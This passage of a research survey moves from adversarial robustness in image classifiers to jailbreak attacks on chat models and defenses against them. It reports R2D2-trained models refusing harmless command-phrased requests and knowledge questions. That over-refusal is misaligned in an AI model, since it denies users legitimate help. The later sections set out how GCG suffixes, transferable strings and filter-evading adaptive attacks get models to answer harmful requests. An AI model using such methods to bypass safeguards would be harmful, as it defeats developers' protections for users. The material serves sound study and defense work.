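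They checked for this in two ways on ResNet-18, a small network, with the filter set to replace values within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. Against Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the filter raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under an adaptive attack designed to avoid changes the filter would erase, accuracy was 53.56%, compared with 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 51.56% without the filter. These results suggest a real but smaller gain. However, the adaptive attack does not replace the flat part of the filter with a smooth approximation, which is how Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses with the same weakness. They also did not run it on the network that set the record. The 73.7% from plain adversarial training is therefore the safer figure.

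In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a graph of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy over time. The points up to 2020 rose in a roughly straight line that would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but he said the field had "plateaued". By the figures above, progress slowed sharply but did not stop. The record rose by more than six points between 2019 and 2020, and by fewer than ten in the four years after that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

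### The need for more data

A 2018 proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gives a theoretical reason why extra pictures helped so much. In a simple statistical model, learning to classify under attack takes far more examples than learning to classify without attacks.

Suppose a picture consists of 10,000 numbers. In one class, their true averages form a pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each number has random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A developer with one labeled example can use its numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new picture, small contributions from all 10,000 numbers add up to a score of about 10,000 for the correct class, and noise shifts that total by only about 1,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

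An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with any linear classifier. Weights taken from one example are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 2.5, so the attacker can lower the score by about 12,600, which is enough to flip the label. If the developer averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.6 and the average absolute value to about 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,100, and the label doesn't change.

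Schmidt and colleagues showed that in this model one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, no matter how many numbers make up a picture, while the examples needed for robust accuracy grow roughly with the square root of that number. This shows that a shortage of data can cause the problem even when the network and the training method are fine. The formula doesn't predict how much data CIFAR-10 needs, because real pictures are not patterns of +1s and −1s with noise.

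Real networks show the same shortage. Amini and colleagues report results for one leading CIFAR-10 network, before adding their filter, on its training pictures and on new ones. Without an attack, it got 99.15% of the training pictures and 93.27% of the new ones right, a gap of about 6 points. Under an attack that uses PGD with automatic step sizes, it got 93.44% and 73.87% right, a gap of almost 20 points.

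Rice, Wong and Kolter had described the effect in 2020 as robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new pictures. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new pictures peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training updates) and then declined, while accuracy on the training pictures kept rising. Simply stopping at the peak matched the gains of nearly all the improved training algorithms published since PGD training, and none of the usual remedies for overfitting did significantly better on its own. Some published progress therefore came from comparing new methods with a baseline that had trained for too long.

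### Limits to what scale can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues also used their formulas to estimate how far scale could go. In the simplest case, with perfect generated pictures, the formula for the loss is:

> L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays constant and corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 90% under attack. Reaching that level with current methods would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The estimate extrapolates many orders of magnitude beyond the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but it is still a strong argument against waiting for bigger computers.

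To find out where the remaining 10% came from, they looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions. By their criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer showed the class on their label. In some the object had become unrecognizable, and in others it looked like something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Average human accuracy on the whole test set came to 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula, assuming that people would get everything right that the network did. Without the 727 pictures, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

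The estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team, but it undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 always leaves the label correct. The assumption works for weak networks, where the attack adds what looks like faint static. Against a highly robust network, the attacker has to change what the picture shows, which is sometimes possible within the ball at 32 by 32 pixels.

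Invalid pictures explain only part of the gap, since the network still failed on 1,902 pictures that the panel accepted as valid. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They generated many images by adjusting random noise until a network labeled it, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting "cats" varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the "cats" varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real cat pictures varied in about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If the region that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly all directions, every picture of something else is likely to be near it.

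They prove a version of this for ellipsoids. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random pictures of 3,072 numbers each have an average squared distance of 3,072/6, or 512. If a region spans d directions, only the other 3,072 − d directions contribute a full 1/6 each to its squared distance from a random picture. That squared distance shrinks as d grows, from about 500 to about 50 in their simulation, but the furthest corner of the 8/255 ball lies at a squared distance of only 3. The calculation therefore shows the trend but does not explain the attacks themselves.

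More direct evidence comes from 18 real networks. Those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional regions for "cat" and other classes. This is a correlation, and adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise the accuracy without either change causing the other. Even in the most robust networks, these regions had far more dimensions than the set of real pictures does.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

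Papers on adversarial training usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 average 87.49% on unaltered pictures, 12.01 points below the best ordinary model (99.50%). The average loss is 7.59 points when each model is compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and 7.92 points for the 41 models with an exact match.

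The ten most robust models do better, averaging 93.65% on ordinary images, so recent gains in robustness have not lowered ordinary accuracy. Generated data and larger networks improved both. But the best ordinary model had already reached 99.37% in 2019, and no robust model has come within four points of the current best ordinary model.

The loss of accuracy is clearer on harder datasets. The leading robust model on CIFAR-100 gets 75.13% of unaltered images right and 44.78% under attack, while the best ordinary model gets 96.08% right without an attack. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard allows changes of only 4/255, the leading robust model scores 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack, against 91.00% for the best ordinary model without an attack. Some of the gap comes from differences in model design and training data.

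### Larger changes and other kinds of change

The protection from PGD training weakens as perturbations grow. Amini and colleagues attacked two versions of the same small CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of several sizes. One version had ordinary training and the other had PGD training at 8/255. These figures are from tests without their filter.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | PGD training at 8/255 |
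|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 12.0% |

The PGD-trained network loses about 3 to 6 points of accuracy for each additional 1/255 of perturbation, with no sudden drop at the limit used in training. The MNIST network did drop suddenly, because its rounding trick works only up to a certain perturbation size. The edge of the ball is therefore useful mostly as a place to measure robustness. The network is still somewhat robust a little beyond the edge, but it has almost no robustness at twice the distance, although a person could usually still recognize the picture.

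The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker can make. Besides the ℓ∞ norm, researchers use the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker can leave most pixels alone and change a few by much more than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows.

The balls partly overlap. The PGD-trained network in the table kept 59.98% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of length about 0.5. If an attacker spreads such a change evenly over 3,072 values, each value moves by about 2.3/255, well inside the range the network trained on. Changes concentrated on a few pixels fall outside that range.

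In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh measured how well adversarially trained networks resist attacks inside and outside the norm ball used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept about 71% accuracy under such attacks and about 16% under an ℓ1 attack. Training against ℓ∞ changes also gave little protection against rotations and small shifts, and training on rotated and shifted images gave none against ℓ∞ changes.

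Daniel Kang and colleagues found the same in a broader comparison that year. Using 100 classes of ImageNet, they ran 32 attacks of five types, including JPEG-style compression errors and elastic warping, on networks that had each trained against one type. Resistance to one type did not always carry over to another and sometimes made it worse. How well it carried over also depended on the size of the changes, so testing at only one size could mislead. In a second study, they added attacks that simulate fog and snow, arranged to cause the most errors, and reported that existing defenses offered little robustness to types of attack not used in their training.

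### Training on several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no classifier can resist two kinds of change to its inputs at once, even if its training set includes both. Suppose each input has one strong feature, which is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and thousands of noisy weak features, each averaging +0.05 for class A and −0.05 for class B. A classifier can identify the class from either the strong feature alone or all the weak features together.

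An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each value by 0.1 can lower all the weak features of a class A input so that they look like class B, while the strong feature still points to A. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature of a class B input from −1 to +1 so that it points to A, while the weak features still look like B. The two altered inputs are then identical but have different correct labels, so any classifier is wrong on one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%.

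The features in this example were designed to conflict, and the conflict is milder in real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was worse for each picture. It kept about 66% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 63% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 71% and 66% for networks trained only on the attack being tested. It classified about 61% of pictures correctly under both attacks, whereas the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 16% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

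On MNIST the loss in accuracy was much larger. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could pick among them. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the rounding trick that helps against ℓ∞ changes. The rounding also blocks the gradients that the other attacks need, so those attacks gave the network few examples to learn from during training.

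Developers can widen the protection by training on more kinds of change, with moderate drawbacks in the best cases. But they have to know those kinds in advance, and a network trained on three has the same problem as before when someone tries a fourth.

### Guarantees with a radius

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed in 2019, gives a proven lower limit and works for large networks.

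The method adds random noise to a picture many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each value and the winning label comes up with probability p, where p is more than half. Then no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below R can alter the result:

> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

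The proof depends on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap, one around the original picture and one around the attacked picture. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.2, its cloud moves by 0.2/0.25, or 0.8 standard deviations. For the worst possible classifier, the probability of the winning label would fall to the share of the bell curve left of 1.28 − 0.8 = 0.48, which is 68%, so the label would still win. At a distance of 0.32 the share reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside, so the guarantee holds against any attack within that distance.

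On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of test pictures against any change of length up to 0.5. This ball is much smaller than the ones behind similar figures for adversarial training. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each value by about a third of 1/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A developer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on the noisy copies.

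The guarantee also covers only images within a set distance of the original, and shifting a detailed photograph by even one pixel usually puts it outside that distance. Certification settles whether a better attack exists inside the ball, but the developer still chooses the ball.

### Attackers who don't stay inside the ball

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in 2018 that the norm ball had little to do with real security. They examined the threats that papers used to justify research on tiny changes and could not find a convincing one in which the attacker needed the change to be invisible. In a common example, someone alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but that person could also cover the sign or knock it down. Someone who uploads a banned picture past an automatic filter needs the content to remain recognizable, but can crop it, rotate it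 or add a border. In other cases the attacker doesn't start from a particular picture and can submit whatever works.

They also pointed out that such an attacker may not need to alter anything, since some unaltered pictures already fool the classifier. Adversarial training makes this worse by lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 model with the record for robustness gets 93.6% of unaltered test pictures right, so someone who submits 20 random ones has about a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake. With the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right, the chance is about 10%.

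The usual reply, which Carlini and colleagues made in 2019, is that the norm ball is a necessary first test, because a model that fails there is unlikely to withstand a less constrained attacker. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini also defended worst-case attackers as a way to measure reliability, since a failure that someone cannot cause on purpose won't happen by chance either. He conceded that the field might have set itself too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model and freedom to alter every pixel.

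The reply is a good reason to test models inside the ball, where testing exposed dozens of defenses that would otherwise have looked sound. It is a weaker reason to expect that training for the ball will make a model safe elsewhere. Tramèr and Boneh showed that a network can withstand attacks inside the ball and be almost defenseless against a different kind of small change, and the attackers Gilmer describes are not limited to small changes.

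## The first tests of vision defenses on language models in 2023

In 2023, researchers began testing defenses from image research on chat models. The automatic text attacks available early that year mostly failed, so it was hard to tell whether a model was robust or had only faced weak attacks.

### Why searching over text is hard

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A typical list in 2023 had 32,000 entries. An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a request therefore has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings to choose from, far too many to try them all.

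The main difficulty in attacking text is that tokens don't allow small steps. The attacker has to replace one token with another, such as "cat" with "truck", and a single swap can change the meaning of the whole prompt. The number of options matters less. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images, yet PGD finds one that fools the classifier in a few small steps along the gradient.

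A language model converts each token into a row of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But the gradient is reliable only close to the current token, and other tokens may be far away. Suppose embeddings had just one number, the current token is at 1, the next one up is at 5, and the attacker wants to lower a loss of (x − 2)². At 1 the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so going by the gradient, moving to 5 should lower the loss by 8. The move actually raises the loss by 8, to 9. The loss is lowest at 2, but no token is there, and a user can only type tokens.

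The input to every language model changes in discrete jumps because it consists of tokens. Thermometer encoding, a defense for image classifiers, deliberately introduced similar jumps. A failed attack on text is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if nobody tried to block the gradients.

### The same kind of model, attacked through text and through pictures

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether the attacks or the models explained the failures in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They tried to make models produce short toxic phrases in the middle of harmless conversations, using up to 30 attacker-controlled tokens. When these tokens came after the user's question, ARCA, the better of their two automatic attacks, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat training. It succeeded 61% of the time on Meta's LLaMA, which had no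 refusal training either, but only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that developers had fine-tuned to avoid such output.

Vicuna's fine-tuning seemed to protect it from attack. To check whether the attacks were strong enough to show this, the team built test cases with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million token sequences per case until they found one that made it produce a particular unlikely output. They then used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to search for any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Since the attacks failed on most solvable cases with GPT-2, an easier model, they could not show that Vicuna was safe.

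The team then attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text. In these models, a vision module turns a picture into numbers of the same form as token embeddings and passes them to an ordinary language model. The attacker can compute the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels, and so can use PGD. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 steps, PGD made all four tested models produce the chosen toxic phrase in every trial. The phrases and conversations came from the same collections as in the text experiment.

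One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, is especially informative because its developers attached a vision module to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Both experiments therefore tested the same kind of language model, and the main difference was how easily the attacker could search for an input that worked. The picture attack succeeded, so Vicuna's fine-tuning had not removed its ability to produce the phrases, and the text attacks had failed largely because they were weak.

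The comparison does not prove that some text string would have worked as well as the pictures. A picture can produce combinations of numbers that no sequence of tokens can, and it gives the attacker many more values to adjust. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. The toxic phrases were only one to three tokens long, and the program that scored the attacks just looked for the toxic words, so a few of the successes it counted were answers in which Vicuna swore and then said it was joking.

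### GCG and its cost

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG automatically searches for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to that request. It uses gradients only to pick out promising token swaps, then runs the model to check which ones help. This avoids the problem in the one-number example, where the gradient predicted an improvement but the swap made things worse.

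The table shows how many of 100 harmful texts each of four search methods got a model to output word for word. Each method could use 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. Both models have seven billion weights.

| Search method | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

Tests using only the three older methods would have suggested that Llama 2 Chat was nearly immune. Zou and colleagues built GCG mostly from existing techniques, and its closest relative, AutoPrompt, dated from 2020. They suspected that earlier researchers had missed the opportunity because they were attacking text classifiers, where the altered text has to keep its original meaning and gibberish proves little. When attacking a chat model, any added string will do if it gets the model to answer a harmful request.

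A single string could also work on many requests. The team fitted one string to 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2 Chat.

Strings made on open models also worked on some commercial systems whose weights the team could not see. The attack success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These rates count an attack as successful if any of several strings worked on a request. The best single string for GPT-4 reached 34.5%, compared with 8.0% for requests with no string added. The team thought the GPT models might have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Image researchers already knew that attacks carry over well between a network and its imitator.

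All of these models are old, and GCG is less effective against newer ones. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate falls as models get larger, and that scoring answers by their opening words greatly overstates its success compared with using a judge model to assess their meaning.

GCG tries 512 candidates at each step, so a 500-step run on one model takes about 256,000 evaluations. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) fitted their attack strings to two models at once, which took 513,000 evaluations. An attack on an image can succeed with a single gradient computation. They estimated that text attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks, and this difference strongly influenced how they tested defenses and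 what they concluded.

### A filter for strange text

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested at least one defense from each of the main families of image defenses (detection, preprocessing and adversarial training) against GCG strings. They scored answers by looking for stock refusal phrases, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced useless answers.

To detect attacks, the team used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. GCG strings look like random fragments of words and code, so their perplexity is very high. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, which the team set at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests.

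A long ordinary prompt can hide a short strange string from a perplexity filter, because perplexity averages the log probabilities of all the tokens. If 80 ordinary tokens are followed by 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 8,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 66. A second version of the filter therefore checks the prompt in stretches of ten tokens, so any stretch inside the string would have the string's full perplexity.

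On five open models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of the original GCG strings, and the version that checks text in stretches let through none.

The filters also rejected many harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain version wrongly flagged 6.3% on average and the stricter one 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered these error rates far too high for a filter that discards what it flags, and suggested using the filters to choose which prompts should get further checks.

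They also ran an adaptive attack in which GCG optimized the string for low perplexity as well as for making the model comply. As they put more weight on low perplexity, the attack soon worked no better than sending the harmful request alone. At the highest weight where the attack still had some effect, the strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. On images, by contrast, an attacker can usually evade a detector and fool a classifier at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors.

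However, this adaptive attack was far from the best possible. When the team tried strings of different lengths, one length raised the success rate against the models from 32% to 52%, and the rate of passing the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. If the two outcomes were independent, the share of strings that did both would rise from about 5% to 17%. Such a large gain from changing one setting suggests that the low figures partly reflect how little the attack had been tuned.

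A perplexity filter does not stop a jailbreak that reads like normal prose. A request wrapped in a roleplay has low perplexity, so it passes the filter. The experiment covered only attacks whose text is obviously abnormal.

### Paraphrasing and retokenization

The text equivalent of Defense-GAN is to have a second model paraphrase every prompt before the chat model sees it. The paraphrase should keep the request but lose the odd string. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to do the rewriting, with these attack success rates:

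| Model | No attack | GCG string | GCG string, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could not make a model refuse harmful requests that the model would have answered without the string, and Alpaca, which had hardly any refusal training, answered nearly all of them. The attack's success rate on Alpaca fell slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewriting it.

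An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can attack it too. The team used an open model as the paraphraser and found an input that made it return, token for token, a harmful request with a working attack string. This single demonstration shows that GCG could beat paraphrasing when the attacker had full access. The team left open whether the attack would work on a paraphraser with hidden weights, such as ChatGPT.

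A milder form of preprocessing randomly breaks words into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This should disrupt an optimized string, which depends on its exact tokens, but leave ordinary text readable to the model. The defense cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it raised the success rate of harmful requests with no attack string from 6% to 11%. Vicuna had apparently learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens and refused less reliably when the same words were split.

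### Fine-tuning on attacks without searching for them

Jain and colleagues also wanted to test adversarial training, but the inner maximization required too much compute. In the CIFAR-10 training described earlier, seven steps of PGD meant about eight passes through the network for each picture instead of one. With GCG, each harmful request would need about 256,000 evaluations every time the training used it.

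Their ordinary fine-tuning run took about half a day on four processors. If one in five training examples required its own GCG search, and each evaluation took as long as a training pass, the run would take about 70 years. Evaluations are faster because they don't compute gradients, but even if they took a tenth as long, the run would take seven years.

Researchers also had to decide which training examples to attack. In image training, every picture can be attacked because it has a correct label that the attack tries to change. Most instructions for a chat model are harmless and should get a helpful answer, so there is no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Training only on harmful requests avoids this problem, but the model soon learns to refuse everything.

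As a substitute, the team mixed in human-written attack prompts from an Anthropic collection. These prompts made up 20% of the training examples, and the model learned to refuse them. The team tried this both when fine-tuning LLaMA from the start and when further fine-tuning Alpaca, which already followed instructions.

| Training | Success with no attack | Success with GCG string |
|---|---|---|
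| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Attack prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% |
| Attack prompts added to Alpaca afterwards | 89% | 95% |

The fine-tuning gave practically no protection against GCG. This fits the results for image classifiers, where a network trained on one weak kind of attack had no resistance to a stronger one. But the fine-tuned models still answered 89% to 94% of harmful requests that came with no attack. They had barely learned to refuse, so the experiment could not show whether well-learned refusals would carry over from human-written attacks to optimized ones.

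A stronger version of the training also penalized the model for giving the harmful answers in Anthropic's collection. That model repeated words such as "cannot" and "harm" in reply to most instructions. When the team cut the share of attack prompts to 10% and then 5%, the model repeated a single token instead. The mild and harsh versions failed for opposite reasons, and neither was adversarial training in the min-max sense.

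### Why filters looked more promising for text than for images

Filters and preprocessing had a poor record on images, where adversarial training was the defense that lasted. On text, Jain and colleagues found that filters and preprocessing worked better than adversarial training. They considered this a real difference between the two fields and gave three main reasons for it.

- An attack on text costs so much that a defense which raises the cost further may stop a realistic attacker, even if it could not stop one with unlimited computing power.
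- A short string of tokens gives the attacker few ways to satisfy two goals at once, such as beating a filter and the model behind it.
- Companies usually keep their models and filters secret. An attacker who does have an open model's weights can often remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and has no need of a jailbreak.

Zou and colleagues had expected the opposite two months earlier. They noted that the low success rate of attacks on Claude 2 seemed to come partly from a filter in its chat interface. They also argued that detectors had always failed on images because an attacker could attack the detector along with the model.

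Research on image classifiers gives some reason to agree with them. Tramèr's team broke the k-winners-take-all defense even though the attack took about two million evaluations per image. The networks were much smaller than a language model, but attackers on images also used a lot of computation when a lighter attack failed. GCG's computation is also a smaller burden for an attacker than for a defender. The attacker can make one string and reuse it on many requests, while a developer running adversarial training has to keep searching for new strings as the model changes.

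Most of the evidence for filters was also that existing attacks had failed, which the picture experiment had just shown to be unreliable evidence. ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna reflected a weak search, and GCG's failure to get past the perplexity filter might have had the same cause. Nobody had built test cases with known solutions to check this, as Carlini's team had done for ARCA. Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

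After the GCG optimizer failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of them in plain language and got nearly all of them answered. The reworded requests still had the GCG string attached, so the result doesn't show whether they would have passed a filter, but it shows how much an attacker could gain from ordinary wording.

The conclusion about filters has not held up. Gradient-based search over tokens remained unreliable, but in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a language model to write and revise readable attacks, which got past most of the text detectors they tested more than 90% of the time.

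## Searching for attacks during language-model training: R2D2, embedding-space and latent training

Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed set of human-written attack prompts, and their models gained almost no protection against GCG. PGD training had worked on images because it searched for a new attack against the current weights each time the network trained on an image. In 2024 several groups found ways to do something similar for language models with a practical amount of computation. One reduced the computation needed to search over text, and others perturbed the model's embeddings or hidden activations instead of the text.

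### A stored pool of attack strings

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) along with their collection of harmful requests. R2D2 trains against GCG strings. On a model with seven billion weights, a full GCG search for one request took 20 minutes on a high-end processor. R2D2 avoids starting over each time by keeping a pool of 180 attack strings, each paired with a harmful answer that the string should bring out. Each update of the weights then goes as follows:

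1. Pick 8 strings from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with 5 steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses despite the 8 strings, while also training on ordinary conversations.

After every 50 updates, the procedure also resets a random fifth of the pool, which keeps the strings varied.

Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from image research, where a similar method had saved computation. Each update changes the weights only a little, so a string that nearly worked on the old model is a good starting point for attacking the new one. Over the run's 500 updates, each place in the pool still receives only about 110 GCG steps, with resets in between, while the standard attack runs 500 steps in a row. Training took 16 hours on eight processors. A full search for each of the 4,000 strings picked would have taken about a week on the same machine.

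The loss has three parts. Let P(harmful) be the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to a request with its attack string, and P(refusal) the probability that it gives a fixed refusal instead:

> loss = −log(1 − P(harmful)) − log P(refusal) + ordinary loss

The first part, the "away" loss, lowers the probability of the harmful answer. It is 0.69 when P(harmful) is 50% and 0.01 when P(harmful) is 1%, so it has almost no effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. The second part, the "toward" loss, raises the probability of the refusal. The third is the usual training loss on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and it keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

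### What R2D2 resisted

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers built from the same base without training it to avoid harm. The table shows attack success rates on 400 text requests and also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained against several rounds of human-written attacks.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
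|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | about 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Fixed human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP (like PAIR, but explores several branches) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 made GCG much less effective and lowered every other success rate, though only slightly for TAP, in which a second language model writes readable prompts and revises them after each failure. Copyright requests rarely succeed under any attack, so they lower all of these averages. On the 200 short requests that involved neither copyright nor extra context, GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

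Llama 2 Chat showed the opposite pattern, resisting PAIR and TAP better than GCG. The two models differ in many ways, but the results match those for image classifiers, which resisted the kind of change they had trained on and stayed weak against others. Mazeika and colleagues drew the same conclusion and suggested training on several different attacks.

R2D2's refusals also depended on the form of the request. Without any attack, the model complied with 1% of the 200 short requests but with 48% of 100 requests that came with a supporting text, such as a profile of a person.

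R2D2's testing was weaker than the standard that image researchers had reached by 2020. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG both to train and to test the model, and did not design an attack specifically for it. They argued that adaptive attacks matter most for external safeguards such as filters, and that the robustness of the model itself "can be more easily ascertained with a pre-existing battery of attacks." Image research gives a reason to doubt this, because the k-winners-take-all defense was also part of the network itself and held up far better against AutoAttack's fixed attacks than against an attack designed for it.

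R2D2 reduced the model's usefulness more than the first tests showed. Mazeika and colleagues reported a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, against 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with Zephyr instead and found a bigger gap, 5.74 against 7.28. Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story," and the R2D2 model answered only 17. It did tell a story when asked politely, and in informal tests it also answered a politely worded harmful request that it had refused as a command. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands.

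Common benchmarks can miss this kind of over-refusal because developers usually run knowledge tests without the chat template, the special markers placed around a user's message to a chat model. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the template on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while the original Zephyr refused none.

### Perturbing token vectors

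Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over strings with embedding-space training, which leaves the request's text unchanged and alters the vectors that represent its tokens. In Mistral 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, which can change by small amounts, as pixels can, so PGD works on them. PGD runs for ten rounds and keeps each token's vector within a distance ε of where it started.

In image-classifier training, the search lowers the probability of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success. In language-model training, it raises the probability of one particular harmful answer, because the attacker wants that answer.

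Their main method, CAT, then trains on the altered vectors. Write x for the request and δ for the change to its vectors:

> loss = −½ log P(refusal | x + δ) + ½ log P(harmful | x + δ) − log P(answer | ordinary prompt)

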